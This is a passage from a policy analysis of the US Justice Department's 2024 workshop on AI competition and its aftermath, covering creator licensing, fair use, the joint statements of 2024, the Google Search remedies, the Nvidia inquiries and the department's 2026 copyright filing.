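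In practice an owner can often license the same archive to both developers, and then neither has to outbid the other. A second buyer still helps, because the owner can refuse a poor offer from one and license to the other, but the price may stay well below $5 million.

Competition law can help only with the gap between $1 million and $5 million, by keeping more than one buyer in the market. It can't raise a price of zero, because a developer that doesn't need permission doesn't have to buy anything. Kanter acknowledged this dependence on copyright when he said that creators' incentives would come from competition between models "acting in concert with the IP system". His warning was also about the future, while in May 2024 several large developers were competing and the more immediate question was whether they had to pay anyone.

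The answer depends on fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

Michael Fricklas of Advance Publications argued that payment would make publishers compete to have their content included in training data, whereas if "it's all free, then everybody has all of it". He compared free use to clear-cutting a forest for wood, which works until there are no trees left. The comparison is about future works, where his argument is strongest. Training on an existing article doesn't use it up, but a newspaper that can't afford its reporters will publish fewer new articles.

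Kathi Vidal, director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, said innovators need intellectual property rights to raise money and compete, so weak rights mean fewer new companies. Patents can protect an AI startup's inventions, but copyright can raise the cost of its training data. Vidal wanted a balance that protected literature and music and still allowed "the innovation that you need based on the ingestion of data".

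Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA said the union had won detailed contract terms on digital replicas of actors, including their voices, in less than a year. He said it had made less progress on AI training because "almost every company is scared to limit themselves" while courts were still deciding what fair use allows. A company has little reason to pay for a licence now if it expects to win in court, and if it fears losing, it may avoid signing one so as not to weaken its case.

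Jonathan Taplin and David Lowery were concerned that AI products would replace the works used to train them. Taplin, a former film and music producer, said that "AI clones" take revenue from the artists they imitate. Lowery, a recording artist who teaches music business, compared AI training with licensing a song to a bar, which plays the song but doesn't use it to make a cheaper song that competes with his. The comparison fits a music generator well, but it fits a medical or coding model less well, even one trained partly on books and lyrics, because its users aren't looking for a substitute for a song.

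Lowery (2024), in *Submission of David Lowery*, also argued that licensing would help startups, because works would go to the bidder with "the best idea and highest value use". But bidders also need money, and Savary de Beauregard had just explained how hard it was for startups to get it. As evidence, Lowery compared video streaming, where owners negotiate freely and many services compete, with music streaming, radio and cable television, where the law requires owners to license some uses and a few companies dominate. These industries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. For instance, cable companies face little competition partly because laying a second cable is expensive.

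### Collective licensing

Fricklas favoured private collective licensing because negotiating with every writer and musician separately would be slow and expensive. Small newspapers could offer their content through a single organisation, and the "tens of thousands" of businesses he expected to adapt AI models would have one place to buy it. Bars already license music this way, paying an organisation such as ASCAP or BMI for the right to play songs by many writers.

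The owners compete with one another, so if ten publishers agree on a price for their archives, they risk breaking the Sherman Act's ban on price fixing. A collective licence can have the same effect, because the buyer faces a single seller instead of competing publishers. This could usefully offset a dominant AI company's bargaining power, but a small developer would face the same single seller. Crabtree-Ireland's union doesn't have this problem when it bargains for employees, since federal law exempts labour unions from much of antitrust law. Freelance writers and publishers generally have no such exemption.

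The US Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) partly answers the Division's question about safeguards. It explains that courts have found that collective licensing is not inherently anticompetitive if buyers can still deal directly with individual owners. The Office asked the Justice Department for guidance, including on whether an antitrust exemption would be useful.

Lowery wanted collective licensing to be voluntary, and objected to the court decrees that require songwriters' organisations to license their music at prices set by judges. The Division obtained those decrees against ASCAP and BMI because it was worried about their power as sellers. An organisation that licensed creative works for AI training might face similar limits, so creators who ask the Division for help could end up with the kind of price control Lowery opposes.

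Other panelists had practical doubts. According to Hogan Lovells, some noted that a system designed for many small customers doesn't suit negotiations with a few very large ones. Taplin doubted that there would be many AI companies left to license to, in which case creators would again face the single buyer in Kanter's argument.

### The case that training is fair use

No one on the creators panel argued that developers should be able to train on copyrighted works without paying, but CCIA did in its written comment. It argued that AI models learn from the widest possible variety of public material, and that fair use exists to balance creators' rights with this sort of innovation. It called a licensing requirement "essentially impossible" because models need so much data, there are no complete records of who owns what, and copyright applies automatically to nearly everything people write.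 Under such a requirement, it said, developers might turn to books more than a century old and reproduce the prejudices in them.

This argument is persuasive for the web as a whole, where millions of people own small amounts of text, but much less so for Condé Nast's magazines or a record company's catalogue, whose owners are easy to find and willing to sell. A rule could require developers to license large collections without making them track down the author of every forum post.

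In *Comment in re*, his comment on the workshop, Derek Slater (2024) argued that new barriers to training data would protect companies like Google from competition. Google has scanned some 40 million books at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and few others could afford to do the same. Slater also argued that large media companies would collect most of the fees, because one artist's work adds very little to a model trained on billions of items. He complained that the panel had "effectively ignored" artists who use AI in their own work.

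Crabtree-Ireland had claimed the opposite, that training AI on work without paying for it favours the biggest companies. Slater's argument is stronger here. Free data costs a startup no more than it costs Google, while a licence fee is harder for the startup to afford unless the price depends on the buyer's size. But a rule that makes it easier to enter the AI industry could still leave too little money for new journalism and music, which Slater's argument doesn't cover.

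As of 5 November 2026, US courts had still not settled whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). In 2025, in cases against Meta and Anthropic, two federal judges held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The Justice Department sided with the developers in the New York Times case in September 2026, according to *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026).

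That same month Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a rival search tool on material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal case summaries, lost on appeal. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges took care to say that this was not a generative AI case. Ross had set out to replace the product it learned from, so the case resembles Lowery's complaint about music more than it resembles the training of a general-purpose model.

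The trial judge in the Ross case had also counted harm to a "potential market for AI training data", as quoted by Sag (2025) in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. This reasoning would help publishers such as Fricklas's, who could point to lost licence fees even if no reader had stopped buying their magazines. But it is partly circular, because developers will pay for licences only if the law requires them to or they fear it might. Each licence publishers sell weakens this objection, because it is evidence of a real market that free use could harm.

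## What the Antitrust Division said and did afterwards

In early June 2024, about a week after the workshop, news organisations reported that the Antitrust Division and the FTC had agreed who would investigate which AI companies. The Division would investigate the chipmaker Nvidia, and the FTC would investigate Microsoft and OpenAI. This was the Division's first reported step after the workshop. The Justice Department's support for AI developers in the New York Times case came more than two years after the workshop.

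According to the Congressional Research Service, the Division was reportedly investigating whether Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch to another supplier and penalised those who didn't use its chips exclusively. The FTC was reportedly examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and whether Microsoft's licensing terms stopped customers from moving their data from its Azure cloud to a competitor's.

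The workshop probably didn't prompt the Nvidia inquiry, though it may have taught the Division's staff something about chips. The agencies must have wanted these investigations before they divided them up, and a week is very little time for a public discussion to create that interest. The inquiry does match one of the day's themes, since Victor Peng of AMD had warned at Stanford about closed systems of chips and software.

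### The joint statements of 2024

On 23 July 2024 Jonathan Kanter signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Competition and Markets Authority, 2024) with Lina Khan of the FTC, Sarah Cardell of the UK's CMA and Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission. It identified three risks. A few companies could control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that developers need. Large digital companies could extend their existing power into AI, for instance by controlling how it reaches customers. Partnerships and investments could also let major companies undermine or absorb potential rivals.

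Karen Croxson had presented almost the same three risks at Stanford, in the same order. But the CMA had already set them out in April 2024, and its chief executive signed the joint statement, so the CMA's own work is a more likely source than the workshop. The signatories didn't name the workshop, though they may have meant to include it in the "variety of documents and fora" where they had recognised AI's potential. The Department of Justice's press release announcing the statement, *Leaders of Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission, European Commission* (2024), doesn't mention it either.

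The passage on creators is closer to Kanter's speech. The officials warned that creators with too few buyers for their work could face monopsony power, and that this could harm the free flow of information. Kanter had made this one of his main concerns, but it isn't among Croxson's three risks. The Division may have contributed the passage, though Khan's agency could have done so too. Even if it came from Kanter, he had given his speech before the panels began, so the passage wouldn't be evidence that the panelists changed his opinion.

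The officials also agreed on three principles:

- **Fair dealing** means that powerful companies should not use tactics that shut out competitors.
- **Interoperability** means that products from different companies should work together. The officials promised to examine closely any claim that this would sacrifice privacy or security.
- **Choice** means that customers should be able to leave a supplier, and creators should have more than one buyer. It also means checking that partnerships between large companies and newcomers aren't a way around merger law.

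Many others had argued for interoperability before Peng did. The Division's settlement with Microsoft two decades earlier required the company to share the technical information that other firms needed to make their software work with Windows. The principles created no new duties for companies, and each authority could still make its own decisions.

In October the G7 competition authorities issued a broader communiqué. Sokler, Hecht and Fjeld (2024), in *G7 Competition Authorities, Including DOJ and FTC, Release Joint Statement*, describe it as a successor to the July statement and don't mention Stanford. The authorities repeated July's warning that algorithms could help companies fix prices, and added one about large companies hiring a startup's key staff to avoid a merger review. They also went further on creators, noting, much as Kanter had, that AI depends on human "knowledge, art, writing,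 and ideas". They warned that a dominant developer could both underpay creators and keep smaller AI companies from using the same works. The second danger partly answers the objection that payment protects big companies, because an exclusive licence can shut out even a startup that could afford to pay.

In its last known AI filing under the Biden administration, the Division joined the FTC on 10 January 2025 in submitting a statement of interest in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Musk had alleged that the two companies' boards improperly overlapped. The agencies argued that companies can't defeat such a claim just by saying the overlap has ended, according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* (2025). Otherwise, a company could place someone on a rival's board, learn its plans and escape the rule by withdrawing that person once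 somebody sued. The agencies took no position on whether Musk's facts were right.

### Gail Slater's speech

In *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, on 18 September 2025, Kanter's successor, Slater, agreed with much of what speakers had argued at Stanford. She praised open models because startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider, and she wanted Little Tech to have the chance to become the next Big Tech. She warned that early regulation entrenches large companies because only they can afford to comply, and that some of them lobby for such rules.

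Slater's 25 footnotes don't cite the workshop or the joint statement, and they give other sources for most of these opinions. On open models, she quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. On regulation, she cited a 2017 speech by Makan Delrahim, who led the Division during Trump's first term and also argued that antitrust enforcement reduces the need for rules. David George of Andreessen Horowitz had made a similar argument at the workshop, but Slater could have taken it from Delrahim.

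Slater also qualified her praise for openness, saying that a model is not truly open if a single vendor maintains it, exerts "unwarranted influence" and imposes restrictions. For many of the best-known open-weight models, a single company sets the licence and decides whether to release another version. Slater didn't say which of these models would count as truly open.

Slater's remarks on health data resemble Ben Handel's. She said that companies may want to merge with businesses that hold sensitive data, such as healthcare data, and may buy data to keep it from rivals. Handel had complained about UnitedHealth's purchase of Change Healthcare, but the Division had already made that complaint when it sued in 2022. Slater cited the merger guidelines that the Division and the FTC issued in 2023. Susan Athey, who later ran the workshop's programme, had led the Division's work on them, so Athey's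 documented influence on this part of the speech came through the guidelines rather than the workshop.

The clearest link is to the joint statement, in which the four officials wrote that competition and innovation "will likely be greater the more that AI products and services" and their inputs can work with one another. Slater promised to scrutinise companies that use privacy as an excuse for refusing interoperability, then used the officials' sentence without the words "competition and". She or her staff almost certainly reused the 2024 text. This is good evidence of continuity inside the Division across two administrations, but not of influence from Stanford, because the joint statement has no documented connection with the workshop.

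Slater's argument about viewpoints was mostly new. She feared that a few foundation models could impose their developers' preferences on the many products built on them, and she saw competition as the best protection because people could then choose a model with a different outlook. The joint statement had also mentioned the "marketplace of ideas", but the officials' concern there was that AI companies would underpay the people who supply information.

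Payment for creators was no longer a topic. She discussed data at length, including the growing value of private collections as developers exhaust public data, but not the people who write or record the material. She also did not mention partnerships between cloud companies and model developers, although the Division had put "exclusive vertical stacks" first among its questions after the workshop.

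### The Google Search remedies

Slater's best example of enforcement was the Division's case against Google. A federal court found in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, and in September 2025 it decided what Google had to do to remedy this. The decision matters for AI because chatbots need a search index, a huge catalogue of web pages, to answer questions about recent events. Newcomers find it hard to build a good one because a search company improves its results by learning what people want from their queries, and better results attract more users, who produce more queries.

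The court ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors, including AI companies, and to supply them with search results. A small AI company could then offer up-to-date answers without first attracting as many users as Google. The order went further than anything the workshop's chips panel had proposed, because it required a dominant company to supply its rivals.

The Justice Department filed the case in 2020, so it did not result from the workshop. The case raises doubts about Slater's comparison of regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel. She argued that enforcement is better suited to a young industry because it targets particular companies after they have broken the law. But she also said that Google had monopolised search for more than a decade, and almost five years passed between the lawsuit and the remedies. A startup that needed the data in 2020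 may not have survived to receive it. Once a court orders a company to share data, somebody also has to decide which competitors qualify and check that the company complies, which is similar to regulation.

An AI company with access to data may still struggle to reach customers. By the time of the 2025 SIEPR Economic Summit, Athey had left the Division and returned to Stanford. According to SIEPR's *The next battleground in antitrust?* (2025), she thought a new company had its best chance in 15 years of entering the market for mobile devices, because AI newcomers were finding it too hard to get their products onto existing ones. For example, an assistant that reads a user's messages and books a taxi needs permissions that the maker of the phone's software can refuse. The four-layer AI stack that Andrew Ng described at the workshop stops at applications and leaves out the devices they run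 on. Athey expected regulation to arrive too slowly to help, so she had less faith than Slater in waiting.

### Nvidia's chips and acquisitions

Slater was no longer in charge by June 2026. The acting head at that time, Omeed Assefi, was planning to leave, Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head*. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward then took over direct oversight. In July, Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to the FCC's *Chairman Carr Congratulates Adam Candeub on Nomination* (2026).

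The Nvidia inquiry continued after these changes. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), by October 2026 the inquiry covered the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and how it sells chips, including whether it had pressured buyers. The Justice Department had also begun to ask about two large transactions.

The first was a $20 billion deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives, but didn't buy the company. The Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review. Companies have to notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them, but a licence combined with job offers may fall outside that requirement. After such a deal, the smaller company still exists but may no longer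 have the people it needs to compete. Kanter and the other signatories had warned about this kind of deal in July 2024, and the G7 authorities had specifically mentioned hiring.

The second was Nvidia's agreement in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models and data, for $12.9 billion. Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would gain control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia might, for instance, give more prominence to models that run best on its own chips, or learn early which new models were becoming popular. It promised to keep the platform open. Developers could also post their models elsewhere, so the danger depends on how many would move and whether their users would follow.

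This inquiry connects two subjects that the workshop treated separately. Some speakers hoped that open weights would let customers escape a dominant model developer, and others feared dependence on one chip company. If Nvidia controlled the main place to find open models, customers could become less dependent on a dominant model developer but more dependent on Nvidia. But the reports rely on unnamed sources and don't mention the workshop, and the Department declined to comment on the Hugging Face inquiry. Officials who ask questions about a merger may also decide that it is lawful.

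### The copyright filing

Kanter had wanted competition to give creators a fair price for their work. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told a federal court in New York that developers should not generally need a licence to train AI on creators' work. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) supports OpenAI and Microsoft against the New York Times and other copyright owners.

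The legal argument depends on separating training from a model's later output. The government's lawyers argued that a developer copies articles during training so that the model can learn patterns in language, and that nobody reads the copies. They considered this use "extraordinarily transformative", meaning its purpose is very different from that of the original articles. If the model later reproduces an article for a user, a court can judge that output separately.

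The lawyers then argued that AI output counts as harming the market for a work only if it is a close substitute for that work. On this view, an AI-written thriller can take sales from a novelist without counting against the developer, so long as it doesn't copy protected parts of the novelist's work. They rejected the theory of market dilution, which Judge Vince Chhabria had put forward in a case against Meta. He reasoned that AI could flood the market with competing works and discourage people from writing. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, notes that publishers rely on this theory in recent lawsuits against Google and Meta. The theory also resembles the complaint that Jonathan Taplin and David Lowery made at Stanford about AI products replacing the music they were trained on.

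To counter Chhabria, the lawyers cited Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. Nobody thinks she owed Hemingway money for every book she later published. But the example doesn't address Chhabria's concern about the scale of the competition, because Didion was one writer and couldn't produce thousands of books a day.

The lawyers also argued that requiring AI companies to pay licence fees could create an oligopoly in training, because only the largest might be able to pay, and could subsidise "old mainstream media companies". Derek Slater had made much the same argument in his comment on the workshop, but this passage of the filing cites neither his comment nor the workshop. The lawyers did not estimate the fees. Training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so modest fees might do little more to keep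 companies out, though very large ones could exclude all but a few.

On the workshop's question about collective licensing, the filing notes that in March 2026 the administration encouraged Congress to consider allowing collective systems for rights holders, but did not say when developers would need a licence. A collective has little to sell if the law already lets developers train for free, though the lawyers pointed out that publishers could still charge for special access, for example to paywalled or live material.

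### Whether the filing speaks for the Division

The filing names nobody from the Antitrust Division. It lists Woodward and Brett Shumate, who heads the Civil Division, and Michael Weisbuch, one of Woodward's advisers, signed it. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* in the 2025 case on competition between viewpoints in news did name Slater and several of the Division's lawyers. Copyright isn't the Division's field, so its absence is not strange in itself, but it is more noticeable because the filing makes an argument about oligopoly.

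Woodward was overseeing the Division when his name went on the filing, so he almost certainly knew that the Division was interested in the subject. But he holds a higher post with wider responsibilities, and nothing on record shows that the Division's lawyers wrote the argument or agreed with it. The filing states the US government's position, and it would be wrong to call it the Division's reversal of Kanter's policy.

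The two positions also conflict less than they seem to. Kanter was concerned with the market in which creators sell their work, and the government's lawyers with the market in which companies sell AI models. The government changed which market it chose to protect.

Critics objected to both the filing's content and how the Department produced it. The Times disputes that training is transformative. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), it also argues that two earlier rulings for AI developers don't apply, because the authors in those cases hadn't shown that AI outputs competed with their books. Fischer and Flynn's *Scoop* (2026) reports that Vivek Shah, who runs the publisher Ziff Davis, called the government's reasoning muddled. The government treated licensing as a burden but took no position on whether it was feasible. This can be consistent, since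 a workable licensing system might still favour large companies, but the court has no estimate of how serious the burden would be.

Fischer and Flynn also found that the filing had surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The Copyright Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, had appeared to endorse market dilution in a 2025 report. The administration then tried to dismiss her, and the government's lawyers told the court that her view deserved no deference. Fischer (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that a group of House Democrats prepared a letter in November 2026 asking for drafts of the filing and the names of any companies that had contributed to it. They suspected bias, though they gave no evidence of outside influence, and noted that the administration had earlier favoured leaving the question to the courts. Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) agreed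 with the filing's argument but denied that the Department had any credibility.

### No lawsuits over generative AI

As of 13 November 2026, neither the Justice Department nor the FTC had sued a company for anticompetitive conduct related to generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Google order came from a case about search, not generative AI.

The Division may have filed no lawsuits because officials found nothing illegal. Exclusive contracts, for instance, are often lawful, and become a problem mainly when a powerful company uses them to shut out competitors. The Division may also have had other priorities, or too few people. In October 2026 Woodward urged some of its lawyers to take temporary posts in a new division that prosecutes fraud, according to CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* (2026). Or the investigations may need more time. The Congressional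 Research Service notes that some may still be under way, and Nvidia doesn't expect to complete its purchase of Hugging Face until the first half of 2027.
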